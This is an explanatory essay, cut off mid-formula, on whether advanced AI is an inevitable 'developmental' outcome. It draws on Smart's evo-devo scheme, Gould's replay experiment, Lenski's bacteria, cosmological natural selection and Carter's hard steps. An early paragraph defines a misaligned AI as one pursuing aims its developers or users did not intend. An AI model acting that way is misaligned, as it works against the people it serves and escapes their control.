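# Is the emergence of AI inevitable? Evolutionary and developmental views of the future

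## What do "evolutionary" and "developmental" mean when said of the future?

Futurists, philosophers and historians of technology disagree about whether the emergence of advanced artificial intelligence is inevitable. Some hold that it is a stage technological species reach by many routes, much as embryos of one species grow into the same adult form. On that view, people can change how and when AI arrives but not whether it does, and some who hold it also expect the result to be benign. Critics answer that AI's arrival, its character or both depend on choices and accidents that could have gone differently. The dispute takes its vocabulary from biology, where "evolution" and "development" mean different things, and much of the disagreement depends on what the borrowed words mean.

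Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, regardless of how it works inside or whether it has conscious experience. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment differs from ordinary malfunction because a misaligned system may be highly competent, and from misuse because it can occur without a malicious user.

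### Twins and frogs

Identical twins grow from one fertilised egg and carry almost exactly the same genes. They pass through the same stages in the same order, with limb buds forming before fingers and milk teeth before adult teeth. But they differ in fine details, such as their fingerprints, the wiring of their brains and the microscopic structure of their organs.

Chance probably accounts for part of the difference, since molecules in a cell move at random and small irregularities accumulate as a body grows. *Genetic, environmental and stochastic factors in monozygotic twin discordance* lists fingerprints among the traits in which this randomness may make twins differ, but cautions that researchers cannot easily separate its effects from those of the environment. Klaus Gärtner split eight-cell animal embryos in two, placed each half in a different surrogate mother and compared the genetically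 identical animals that resulted. *What makes each of us unique?* reports that genes and shared environment left 70–80% of the variance in body weight unexplained, and attributes that share to chance during growth. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, genetically identical fish came to behave differently although the experimenters had standardised their housing as far as they could. One proposed explanation is that tiny early differences, for instance in water temperature, reinforce themselves until each fish behaves in its own way.

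At a larger scale, growth is very regular. A person's two arms grow to almost the same length, although *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* notes that they have had no means of communicating since early foetal life.

John Smart, a systems theorist and futurist, built a general scheme on this contrast. He defines the two terms in his chapter of *Evolution, Development and Complexity* (Georgiev, Smart and colleagues, 2019), a collection of papers on complex systems. Evolutionary processes are contingent, partly random and diversifying, and they create new information. Developmental processes are predictable and convergent, and they conserve and build on old information so that a system can maintain and reproduce itself. What counts as new or old depends on the system's life cycle. In Smart's example of a frog, the random shuffling of genes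 into its eggs or sperm and the exact arrangement of its cells are evolutionary, while whatever recurs in every frog of the species is developmental. If both kinds of process were rerun, an evolutionary one would give different results each time, while a developmental one would reach much the same stages even if the starting details varied.

Evolutionary and developmental processes run in the same animal at once, and which one an observer notices depends on scale. Smart observes that most of what happens inside two twins looks random at the level of molecules, and that their resemblance appears only from across the room. He thinks the developmental share is small. About 5% of DNA is highly conserved across humans, mice and rats, and changes to it typically stop or seriously damage growth. Smart calls the general pattern the 95/5 rule. The percentage describes genomes, and he says the evidence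 for extending it to other systems that reproduce is early.

The distinction is harder to apply outside biology. Biologists can sort a frog's features into evolutionary and developmental ones because they have seen many frogs. Smart says a developmental process is predictable to someone who has watched an earlier life cycle, or who has the right model and enough computing power. Nobody has watched another technological civilisation, so when Smart calls AI developmental, as part of a larger conjecture about the universe, the claim relies on a model. That model needs support from something other than repeated observation.

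### How biologists use the words

Smart's "evolution" is narrower than the ordinary biological term. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) lists four basic processes. Mutation and recombination produce genetic variants, which then spread or disappear through natural selection and genetic drift (luck). All involve chance except natural selection, which systematically favours the variants that fit an environment and can push separate lineages to similar results. Biologists call this convergent evolution, but Smart would call it development, because he reserves "evolution" for whatever diverges. Evo Devo Universe, a research community that he co-founded, accepts that the two processes together make up what people usually mean by evolution in living things. So someone who calls AI a developmental outcome in Smart's sense can agree that competition and selection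 produced it, and is claiming that they would do so again.

The word "evolution" has changed meaning before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution and Development*, writers from the late seventeenth century commonly used it for the growth of an individual. Darwin avoided the term in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, probably to keep his theory apart from that older meaning.

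Evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, differs from Smart's project despite the shared name. Biologists in this field study how the growth of embryos changes over evolutionary time, and how existing patterns of growth make some evolutionary changes more likely than others. Love (2024), in *Evolution and Development Conceptual Issues*, describes a classic example. Frogs that have evolved to have fewer toes on their hind feet have lost the equivalent of the big toe, whereas salamanders have lost the equivalent of the little toe. In 1985, Alberch and Gale traced this difference to the order in which the toes grow, because each group loses the toes that form last.

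The pattern of growth constrains evolution in different directions in frogs and salamanders, because each group inherited its own order of growth. A constraint can hold reliably within one line of descent and still be an accident of that line. Anyone who uses constraints to argue that all technological species reach a certain stage must therefore show that the constraints come from something those species all share, such as physics or the economics of computation, and not from a peculiarity of humans.

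Development does not always converge on one outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all multicellular organisms show developmental plasticity, meaning that the same genes can produce different normal bodies in different environments. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines whether an egg hatches as male or female. Even in biology, then, development reaches the same end only over some range of conditions, so a claim that something will develop toward a particular end is incomplete unless it specifies that range.

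### The replay test

Most writers on this subject use a thought experiment from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes his judgement that the chance of anything like human intelligence reappearing was "vanishingly small".

The idea becomes more useful as an explicit probability. Choose an outcome O, a date T and a range C of changed conditions, and imagine a very large number of reruns whose conditions come from that range. Then

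P(O by T, given C) = reruns in which O occurs by T ÷ all reruns.

A value near 1 means O is developmental over that range. If O actually happened but the value is low, O was contingent, meaning it would often not have happened if some earlier event had gone differently.

Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* shows that Gould was not consistent about C, sometimes describing reruns from an identical starting point and sometimes reruns with a slight early alteration. If the start is identical, only real chance can make the reruns differ, so in a strictly deterministic world the probability would always be exactly 0 or 1. If the start is altered, outcomes can vary even without chance. Beatty thinks Gould meant the identical version. The altered version is usually the practical one for questions about technology, since people want to know whether AI would have come without a particular inventor, company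 or war.

How much one changes also matters. Smart illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The same small repeating structures appear from most starting patterns, but they depend critically on the rules. Removing Alan Turing from the history of computing is like changing the starting pattern, while removing cheap energy or putting a different species in charge is closer to changing the rules. If an outcome would still occur after the first kind of change, that is only weak evidence that it would occur after the second.

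An experiment that Richard Lenski and his colleagues have run on the bacterium *E. coli* shows how the probability of an outcome depends on the date by which it must occur and on the starting point. They began with twelve identical populations in identical conditions, in a medium containing citrate, which the bacteria could not use as food when oxygen was present. At 30,000 generations no population had acquired the ability. By 31,500 one had, and Blount and colleagues report that it was still the only one after more than 65,000. When the team thawed frozen ancestors of that population and reran its history from a later starting point, the ability arose repeatedly, because earlier mutations had made it much more probable than it was at the original start.

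We have only one run of human technological history, and even twelve runs give only a rough estimate of a probability. One success in twelve is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true value between about 0.2% and 38%.

Whether O has appeared more than once also depends on how it is described. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood to eat. "An animal that digs grubs out of wood" has therefore appeared more than once, but "a bird that does so with its beak" excludes the aye-aye. Blount and colleagues find the same pattern in laboratory replays of evolution, where populations resemble one another most in overall fitness, less in particular traits and least in the underlying genetic changes.

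A narrow outcome cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that some society builds a thinking machine by the year 2500 in 90 of 100 reruns of modern history. In 40 of those 90, the machine is a neural network trained on examples. Large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that now power most chatbots, spread during the 2020s in only 2 of those 40. Machine intelligence would then have been nearly certain, even though large language models in the 2020s were a fluke.

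Almost any outcome can look developmental if described broadly enough, or like luck if described narrowly enough. The description should be as specific as the conclusion requires. Someone who argues that AI will be benign because it is developmental needs to show that benign AI, not just AI of some sort, has a high replay probability.

### Three things "inevitable" can mean

People who call AI inevitable may mean that it would emerge again if history were rerun, that it cannot be stopped now, or that it will have the same character whenever and however it arrives. Everyday cases show that one of these can be true without the others.

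If we reran the spring in an untended vegetable plot with different winds and seeds, weeds would come up nearly every time, though the mix of species would vary. A gardener with a hoe could still keep them down. Similarly, a high replay probability across histories in which nobody resists an outcome is poor evidence about histories in which somebody does.

When a wine glass has just slipped off the table and no one can reach it, its fall is unstoppable. But the glass didn't have to fall, because in most reruns of the dinner no one's elbow touches it. It also might bounce, crack or shatter when it lands.

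Bleach spilled on a black shirt always leaves a paler patch. But most washing days pass without a spill, and a cap on the bottle prevents one.

The same independence holds for AI. Evidence that inventors often reach the same device separately helps us judge recurrence, while rivalry between today's companies and governments affects whether anybody can stop AI from here. Neither kind of evidence is directly relevant to what aims the resulting systems would have.

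Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, does not settle these questions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism, the view that events are destined to occur whatever anyone does. If a gardener keeps a bed clear by hoeing, the hoeing is a cause of the result even in a deterministic world, and without it the weeds would have grown. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Freedom Evolves* that a deterministic universe need not be one in which everything is inevitable. Steward (2006) examined and disputed his argument in *Determinism and inevitability*. Their disagreement is about free will, and most claims about AI do not depend on resolving it, because different choices have different consequences whether or not earlier causes fixed them.

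### Prediction and control

Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse years ahead, and nobody can change it. The date of a scheduled election is about as easy to predict, but a legislature could move the election or a coup could cancel it. Predictions of the election date succeed because officials, courts and voters keep doing things they could stop doing.

Smart's scheme blurs this difference. A table in his chapter in Georgiev and colleagues lists "predictability", "necessity" and "destined" as developmental, and their opposites, "unpredictability", "chance" and "random", as evolutionary. He also places free moral choice among the unpredictable paths and machine intelligence among the predictable destinations. The election fits neither side, because it is both predictable and a product of choice.

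Forecasting the arrival of AI may be like forecasting an election, in that it means predicting what engineers, investors and governments will decide. The forecast would fail if enough of them decided otherwise. Or it may be like forecasting an eclipse, which comes whatever people decide. A good forecasting record cannot show which comparison is right, because forecasts can be accurate in both cases. Deciding between them requires evidence about what happens when people try to prevent the outcome.

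## What is the case that AI is a developmental outcome?

Smart treats the emergence of machine intelligence as predictable, more like an eclipse than an election. His reasons come mostly from outside the history of technology. He suspects that the universe develops through stages, somewhat as an embryo does, and that thinking machines are one of those stages.

Smart's claims have become bolder over time. In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), he listed the rise of "postbiological (technological) forms of intelligence" on Earth among several trends that were only "potentially" predictable. In *Evolutionary Development* (2019), he wrote that the shift from biological to machine intelligence "may predictably occur on all planets that harbor intelligent biological life". In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he called postbiological life "an inevitable development" on Earth-like planets, which he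 presumes are everywhere, but added that little science exists to prove or disprove such beliefs.

Smart uses "postbiological" to mean running on technology instead of living cells. He expects postbiological machines to maintain and reproduce themselves, and eventually to need neither a planet nor a working star. A species could build AI that outperforms it at every intellectual task without building such machines. Advanced AI might therefore be a predictable stage even if postbiological life is not.

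His argument can be reconstructed with four premises:

1. Complex systems that reproduce combine open-ended search with a small set of conserved stages.
2. The universe is a system of this kind, and life on Earth-like planets develops as part of it.
3. Machine intelligence is one of the stages.
4. Agents inside the system choose among routes, but the routes lead to the same stages.

Organisms clearly combine search with conserved stages. Smart extends this pattern to stars, ideas and technologies, but the example of stars shows a weakness in the extension. A star passes through a predictable life cycle, and gas from dead stars goes into new ones, which Smart counts as replication. But new stars don't inherit instructions from old ones. Any ball of gas of a given mass and composition goes through much the same sequence because of gravity and nuclear physics. Smart could reasonably answer that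 the sequence is what matters, since a process can converge on the same stages without inheriting anything. But then predictable stages are not evidence that a system reproduces, and he needs separate evidence that the universe does.

### An acorn nobody has seen grow

Smart compares the universe to an acorn, but nobody has watched an earlier universe develop. A person who had never seen an oak could study an acorn for years without guessing that it grows into a tree.

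Smart proposes two substitutes for direct observation. Researchers can compare the results when a similar process occurs more than once in nature, as with twins or separate continents. They can also build simulations, check them against known cases and then apply them to unknown ones. He concedes that simulations of whole universes are still primitive. In the full text of his 2009 chapter in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, he also writes that nobody can yet say how probable different kinds of universe are, and that models in which the universe must produce intelligence rest more on ignorance and assumption than on knowledge.

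A better reply is that testing the claim about AI requires only a second technological species, not a second universe. If astronomers found twenty civilisations and eighteen had built thinking machines, the claim would be well supported, whether or not the universe as a whole develops. So far we know of only one technological civilisation, our own. Finding no signs of others would be consistent with Smart's transcension hypothesis, in which advanced civilisations withdraw into ever smaller and denser domains, but it would not give him any more cases.

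Relying on the single case we have introduces a selection effect. Smart notes that the miscarriage rate falls from 40% of pregnancies at conception to 0.1% at 42 weeks, and he thinks complexity on a planet similarly becomes more secure as it grows. A reader of his 2021 essay, which made a similar comparison, suspected survivorship bias, since embryos with serious defects die early and leave the healthy ones. Smart replied that mature regulatory networks also stabilise an organism. He was unsure which factor mattered more, though he intuitively favoured the networks.

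Nobody can count the planets on which complexity collapsed, the way doctors can count failed pregnancies. Only planets on which it survived have anyone to look back over the record, so the evidence is biased toward survival. Smart answers that the usual calculations of this bias assume a random universe, so they will mislead us if the universe is developing. He may be right, but he has to show that the universe is developing before he can use this argument.

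### Universes that reproduce

The idea that universes might have offspring comes from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed cosmological natural selection in 1992. In his theory, each black hole gives rise to a new universe whose physical constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes whose constants favour black holes leave more offspring. After many generations, most universes would have constants well suited to making the massive stars that collapse into black holes, and life would be a by-product of those conditions.

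Smolin's idea had a testable consequence. If our universe is near a peak for making black holes, small changes to its constants should usually produce fewer of them. From this he derived an upper limit on the mass of neutron stars, the dense remnants of stars that collapsed without becoming black holes. He first set the limit at 1.6 times the mass of the Sun and later raised it to about two. Astronomers have since measured neutron stars of about two solar masses, so even a slightly heavier one could contradict the revised prediction.

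Smart calls Smolin's model a promising start with two faults. It assumes that universes maximise their offspring, whereas real organisms balance the number of offspring against other needs, such as building a body. It also gives intelligence no role. Correcting the first fault protects the theory from the neutron-star test, because the theory would no longer predict that universes maximise black holes. But it also removes the theory's most concrete testable prediction.

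To correct the second fault, Smart proposes "CNS with Intelligence", in which universes that produce intelligence are in some way better at reproducing. He guesses that intelligences late in a universe's life might make black holes and slightly adjust the constants so that the next universe is better suited to life. He compares this to a gardener selecting plants. He rejects the idea that such beings could design a universe from scratch, because any real intelligence can foresee only a little of what a complex system will do.

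In *Entropy and selection* (2017), the evolutionary psychologist Michael Price argues that if universes reproduce under selection, intelligent life is more likely than black holes to be their adaptation for reproducing. In biology, the more improbably ordered a trait is, the more likely it is that natural selection shaped it for some function. Eyes, for example, are more likely to be an adaptation than the colour of blood is. Price applies this reasoning to universes, arguing that intelligent life is the most improbably ordered thing we know of.

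Natural selection on Earth already explains the order in a brain, so the brain gives us no further reason to believe in selection among universes. Price could reply that a universe in which biological selection can get started is itself remarkable. But then the evidence is the constants of physics, and brains add nothing to it.

Selection among universes also requires offspring to resemble their parents. No established physical mechanism carries constants through a black hole into a new universe, and Smart himself treats this only as a possibility. Darwin did not know how inheritance works either when he published his theory, but he could see that puppies resemble their parents. Any resemblance between parent and offspring universes is still hypothetical.

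Smart relies heavily on fine-tuning as evidence, the observation that slightly different constants would apparently have ruled out a long-lived and complex universe. He says most of the 26 or so fundamental constants can change without making a simulated universe unviable, but a few cannot. He compares these few to the 5% of DNA that development cannot do without. His most dramatic example is the cosmological constant, which affects how fast space expands and whose value appears precise to one part in 10<sup>120</sup>.

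He then separates five claims about what the tuning is for. The most modest is that it favours long-lived universes and black holes. More ambitious versions add stars and biological life, then intelligent life that emerges at an accelerating rate, then intelligent life that makes new universes. The most ambitious is that the universe favours life that is increasingly innovative, cooperative and sustainable. The evidence weakens quickly as the claims become more ambitious. With the wrong constants there would be no stars and so no computers, but it does not follow that stars lead to computers. Smart also acknowledges that many leading physicists now prefer a rival explanation, in which there are many universes with different constants and observers find themselves in one that permits observers, whether or not any universe reproduces.

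### Accelerating change

The astronomer Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year. If the universe is 13.7 billion years old, each day stands for about 37 million years and each second for about 430. Earth forms around the end of August, and all of written history fits into roughly the last 12 seconds of 31 December. Smart takes this crowding of events near the end of the year as a sign that the most complex places in the universe change faster and faster. But he wrote in 2009 that the growth of complexity slowed during the first half of the universe's history and sped up during the second.

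The curve also depends on who picks the milestones. Suppose someone chooses events that happened 9,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 333 years ago, so that each is three times closer to the present than the one before. The gaps between them are 6,000, 2,000 and 667 years. In general, if each event is *r* times closer to the present than the last, then

gap after an event = (1 − 1/*r*) × how long ago the event happened.

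On a chart with logarithmic scales this makes a perfectly straight line, which seems to show change becoming infinitely fast at the present day. Any events spaced this way would produce the same line. People make lists like this without meaning to, because they know more about recent events and care more about them. A chronicler in 1500 would have put gunpowder, the printing press and Columbus in the final seconds of the year, and would have seen change speeding up towards 1500.

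A fair test would choose milestones by a rule that ignores how recent they are, then check whether the peak stays at the same date when the list is compiled from a different point in time. The price of computing comes closest to passing, since anyone can work out how many calculations a dollar buys without deciding which historical events are important. Smart cites exponential growth in this figure since at least the 1890s, and thinks intelligent, technology-using life would produce the same trend on any Earth-like planet.

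That growth is real, but it covers little more than a century on one planet, and cheap calculation is not the same as intelligence. The wider evidence is thin, as Smart complains. Between 2009 and 2011 the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, tried at least three times to get American government funding for a database of such trends, and failed each time. Smart suspects a bias against ideas of inevitability, although he says he doesn't know the details. In 2021 he wrote that there was still no science of the acceleration.

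### Density, efficiency and energy

Smart thinks the acceleration has a direction, in that the most successful systems do more with less space, time, energy and matter. He calls this trend STEM compression, after their initials. Galaxies are larger and sparser than planets, and brains pack a lot of activity into a small volume. Computers come next in his sequence because he estimates that the energy they control flows at least a million times faster than in biological neurons.

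His main numerical support comes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who compares systems by energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. The rounded values in Chaisson's *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) rise roughly in the order the systems appeared.

| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | about 1 | 0.0001 |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
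| Earth's atmosphere and upper ocean | 75 | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 900 | 0.09 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Human society | 500,000 | 50 |

Weight for weight, a person gives off thousands of times more power than the Sun. But some machines score far higher than a brain on this measure. Jet engines, which Chaisson acknowledges as outliers, run at thousands of watts per kilogram. An ordinary three-kilowatt kettle with a litre of water in it weighs about two kilograms, which gives 1,500 watts per kilogram, or a hundred times the figure for a brain. One possible reply is that kettles and jet engines are products of human society and arrived after brains did, so their high values fit the historical order. Even so, the measure is a poor guide to intelligence, because it ranks a kettle above a brain.

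The figure for society also depends on what counts as part of it. Chaisson divides the energy people use by their body mass. Buildings, roads and machines outweigh people by more than a thousand to one, and including them would put society's figure below that of plants.

Smart can accept these problems because he treats energy rate density as only one example of compression and also counts gains in efficiency. But efficiency and energy rate density can move in opposite directions, since a better chip may do the same calculation with less power. If both a rise and a fall in energy use count as progress along the trend, it is hard to say what would be evidence against the trend. Smart would need to specify in advance which quantity should rise, in which systems and over what period.

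### Popper on laws and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked large-scale forecasts of history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the view that social science should discover where history is heading. Two of his arguments apply to Smart.

Popper pointed out that life on Earth and human society have each happened only once. A law covers many cases and can fail in any of them, whereas a description of a single process only records what happened. In his example, someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, can't learn from that alone that it will turn into a butterfly. Popper accepted that history contains trends, but he argued that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, and that people who project trends forward tend to overlook those conditions. Computing, for example, kept getting cheaper partly because firms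 kept paying for better factories.

Smart's best defence is that he names conditions that could sustain the trend, rather than just extrapolating it. These conditions include the physical advantages of small, dense machinery and competition among those who use it. Popper accepted predictions that something will happen if certain conditions hold. The strength of the defence depends on the evidence that other technological species would face the same conditions.

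Popper also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that no one can scientifically predict future knowledge, because anyone who predicted it would already have it. He concluded that no one can predict the future course of history. Since AI depends on discoveries, his argument seems to rule out forecasting it.

This argument is weaker against Smart than it first appears. A bystander watching a burglar try all thousand possible combinations of a safe can predict that it will be open by evening without knowing the combination. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to build intelligent machines might still predict that engineers will find a way. The bystander, though, knows that a combination exists and how many there are to try. Human brains give some assurance that matter can be arranged to think, but they are a poor guide to how many arrangements engineers would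 have to try, or whether every technological species would keep trying.

### Machine intelligence as a gateway

Even if the universe develops, machine intelligence need not be one of its stages, just as a frog's development does not include wings. To identify which features are developmental, Smart looks at convergence. He distinguishes traits that help only a few species in particular places from those, such as eyes, that help in the most complex and competitive environments. He calls the repeated appearance of the second kind "optimizing convergence". When only one route leads to greater complexity in the time that competition allows, he calls it a developmental portal, or gateway.

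His candidates for portals include organic chemistry and photosynthesis. In 2015 he added the use of stone tools by early human groups that both competed and cooperated. He also lists machine intelligence, culture and technology as examples of optimizing convergence.

To show that something is a portal, one has to rule out the alternatives, as Smart acknowledges. Chemists can at least investigate other ways of capturing energy besides photosynthesis. The alternatives to machine intelligence include a species that makes itself more intelligent through breeding or gene editing, and a species whose societies settle into a stable arrangement and stop competing. Smart does not rule these out. He says science will need better theories of complexity and optimisation before it can tell strong candidates from weak ones, so machine intelligence is on his list as a proposal.

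Smart suggests that once computers and machine intelligence exist and give an advantage, some individuals, organisations and societies must use them "if they wish to remain at the leading edge". This is plausible, but it explains why people adopt inventions better than why they make them, and it applies only to those who want to stay ahead. For invention itself, Smart points to technologies that several cultures developed separately. The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the same evidence for his version of the argument.

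### Route, pace and destination

The common summary of the developmental view is that people can change the route to AI and the date it arrives, but not whether it arrives. This fits what Smart writes about the route. He leaves the paths open to moral choice, and in the NASA chapter he describes evolution as supplying "unpredictable and creative pathways" and development as supplying the stages they lead to.

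These texts attribute less influence over when AI emerges to people than the summary does. Smart expects computing to accelerate on Earth-like planets with technological life "within some predictable stochastic envelope", regardless of their politics and cultures. This allows for faster and slower histories, but Smart attributes the range of variation to development and does not say that people set the pace.

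His biological model also allows for failure. When biologists say that every frog passes through certain stages, they mean every frog that lives long enough, and the miscarriage figures show how many human embryos do not. Evo Devo Universe states that many of its members worry about the ways humanity's growing abilities could fail or create new threats. Smart considers a future of dehumanising central control improbable but possible after enough bad decisions. So "inevitable" in his sense is best read as meaning that most technological species that survive would reach machine intelligence, though some might never do so.

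The comparison with embryos is weakest on the question of choice. People can read a forecast of machine intelligence, decide they don't want it and try to stop it, whereas the cells of an embryo can't foresee or reject what they are building. Smart's best reply is that knowing the forecast doesn't remove the advantage of using the technology, so rivals will carry on. But that is a claim about how people behave under competition, and the development of embryos doesn't support it.

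### Without the cosmology

The claim about AI does not depend on much of this argument. Even if universes do not reproduce, the constants of physics serve no purpose and cosmic acceleration results from how people choose milestones, technological species would still live under the same laws of physics. Small, fast circuits would still have advantages over large, slow ones, and groups that used intelligent machines might still outcompete groups that did not. These conditions could make machine intelligence recur across many histories.

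An embryo reaches its stages reliably because its ancestors did so and left descendants. If the universe has no ancestors, there is no comparable reason to expect that anything guides technology through its stages, which recur only as far as similar problems have similar solutions. Smart then loses the cosmic support for his expectation that the growth of intelligence protects itself against catastrophe, along with part of his case that advanced intelligence becomes more ethical.

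The more modest argument is easier to test, because researchers can look for convergence among animals, inventors and societies on Earth. It is also easier to refute, because it leaves out selection among universes, which in Smart's full theory could explain why species capable of building computers appear at all. Without that selection, the case for AI as a recurring outcome depends on whether ordinary biological evolution tends to produce such species.

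## Would intelligent life arise again if history were rerun?

Biologists have long argued about whether evolution tends to produce species capable of building computers. Two palaeontologists gave the argument its modern form by drawing opposite conclusions from the fossils of the Burgess Shale in the Canadian Rockies. The shale formed about 511 million years ago, when most of today's basic animal body plans were first appearing.

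### Gould and Conway Morris

Many of the Burgess Shale animals look like nothing alive today. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, reconstruct Gould's argument about them in *Wonderful Life*. He argued that no biologist could have predicted which groups would die out, because the survivors were not obviously more complex, more specialised or more important in their ecosystems. In his view, luck largely decided which groups survived, and later evolution could work only with those groups. Gould saw the same pattern in later events. Land vertebrates descend from a group of fishes whose survival seemed unlikely, and mammals came to dominate only after the dinosaurs had died out. Our own species depended on all of these outcomes.

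Simon Conway Morris also made his name with the Burgess Shale animals, but the magazine *Natural History* places him at the forefront of the opposing camp. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that only a few designs work well and that natural selection repeatedly produces them from different starting points. Image-forming eyes, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). The subtitle of *Life's Solution* is *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. Conway Morris thought something like us would probably evolve wherever life got properly started, but that suitable planets might be extremely rare. He therefore used "inevitable" to mean recurring across reruns, but only in reruns that begin with a living planet like ours.

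Gould accepted that some outcomes repeat, such as the torpedo shape that physics gives fast swimmers wherever they evolve. He thought such regularities too broad to be interesting, and wrote that "almost every interesting event of life's history falls into the realm of contingency". Powell and Mariscal object that he gave no argument for treating broad regularities as less interesting. For AI, the broad outcome is the interesting one, because a species with tentacles could in principle build computers. But Gould's low estimate of the odds applied to anything like human intelligence, so he and Conway Morris did disagree on this question.

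### Replaying bacteria

Lenski's *E. coli* experiment is a small-scale replay of the kind Gould imagined. Since 1988, Lenski's laboratory has moved twelve populations of the bacteria to fresh sugary broth every day and frozen samples every 500 generations. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, but only after each of the twelve had undergone billions of mutations.

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) used the frozen samples to test whether the delay was a long wait for one extremely rare mutation. If it was, bacteria from any date should have had the same tiny chance of acquiring the ability to use citrate. The team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria taken from the first 15,000 generations. In one set of replays, 4 of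 72 populations acquired the ability, all from late samples. The team concluded that an enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how other scientists have interpreted the experiment. In earlier work, they and their colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions that favoured citrate users much more strongly, and obtained dozens of citrate users, some within 100 generations. The two findings are compatible, because an outcome that needs a lucky history in one environment may be routine in another that strongly favours it.

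If intelligence resembles citrate use, its chance of evolving again depends on which traits the environment favors and on where in history the rerun starts. A technological species might evolve fairly often in reruns that start with the apes of ten million years ago, but almost never in reruns that start with the first cells.

### Crows, octopuses and apes

Convergent evolution can serve as a natural replay, but Powell and Mariscal argue that many standard examples are poor ones. *Anolis* lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of body types. Several authors have counted this as evidence against Gould, but the lizards all started with nearly the same genes and pattern of development. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, which was possible only because ants already existed.

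Powell and Mariscal use the term "Gouldian repetition" for cases in which selection keeps reusing machinery that one lineage happened to inherit. Gould's view predicts such cases. "True convergence" does not depend on an inherited accident, so a few examples among distant relatives can be better evidence of it than dozens among close ones. Consistent with this, a review by Blount and colleagues found that closely related lineages tend to repeat one another, while distant ones more often diverge.

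By this standard, chimpanzees are weak evidence about whether human intelligence would recur, because they share most of our evolutionary history. Crows, which use tools, are better evidence, although they too inherited a vertebrate brain. Octopuses, which use tools and solve problems, are better still. Mills and colleagues note that their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm, so complex problem-solving has evolved at least twice from very simple beginnings. But both lineages inherited nerve cells, and Powell and Mariscal warn that even very distant relatives can share old genetic machinery, so the octopus is at best a replay of evolution from the first simple nervous systems onward.

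Only our own lineage has developed cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the tools it inherits until the results are beyond what any individual could invent. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought human intelligence was highly improbable because only one of perhaps 50 billion species has evolved it. But these species are not independent trials, because most have close relatives that live in much the same way. Carl Sagan replied to Mayr that there may be many routes to intelligence, each very unlikely, that together make it probable.

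Advanced technology has arisen only once on Earth, but this is weaker evidence that it is unlikely to arise than it seems. People went from farming to computers in about 12,000 years, which is almost no time in evolution, so the first species to develop advanced technology will nearly always find that no other has done so yet, even if several would have within the next 50 million years. The first species may also eliminate its competitors. Mills and colleagues note that it is unresolved whether our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

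The long delay before a technological species appeared is better evidence. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why such a species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Animals with good senses, limbs and fairly large brains have existed for much of that time without developing cumulative technology.

Language may be what was missing. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes two views of how language originated. One is that selection improved it gradually, as it did the eye, which would make a second origin easier to imagine. The other is that it appeared suddenly as a by-product of other changes. If language needed a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, a rerun might almost never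 produce it.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate how improbable intelligent life is from when it appeared on Earth. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. Humans therefore appeared late in the time available for intelligence to evolve.

Carter assumed that the pace of evolution has nothing to do with how long stars burn. He compared the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence with the life of the Sun. If that time were much shorter, we should have appeared when Earth was young. If the two were about the same, that would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred the third possibility, that evolution typically needs much longer. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so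 before their star burned out, usually near the end.

He suggested that intelligence depends on a few hard steps, each so improbable that its average waiting time is longer than the time available. Suppose there are *n* of them, which must happen in order during a window of length *T*. Once the previous step has occurred, step *i* has a constant chance λ<sub>i</sub> per billion years. The probability density for the steps happening at times *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on is

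λ<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub></sup> × λ<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>2</sub>(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> × … × λ<sub>n</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>n</sub>(*t*<sub>n</sub> − *t*<sub>n−1</sub>)</sup>.

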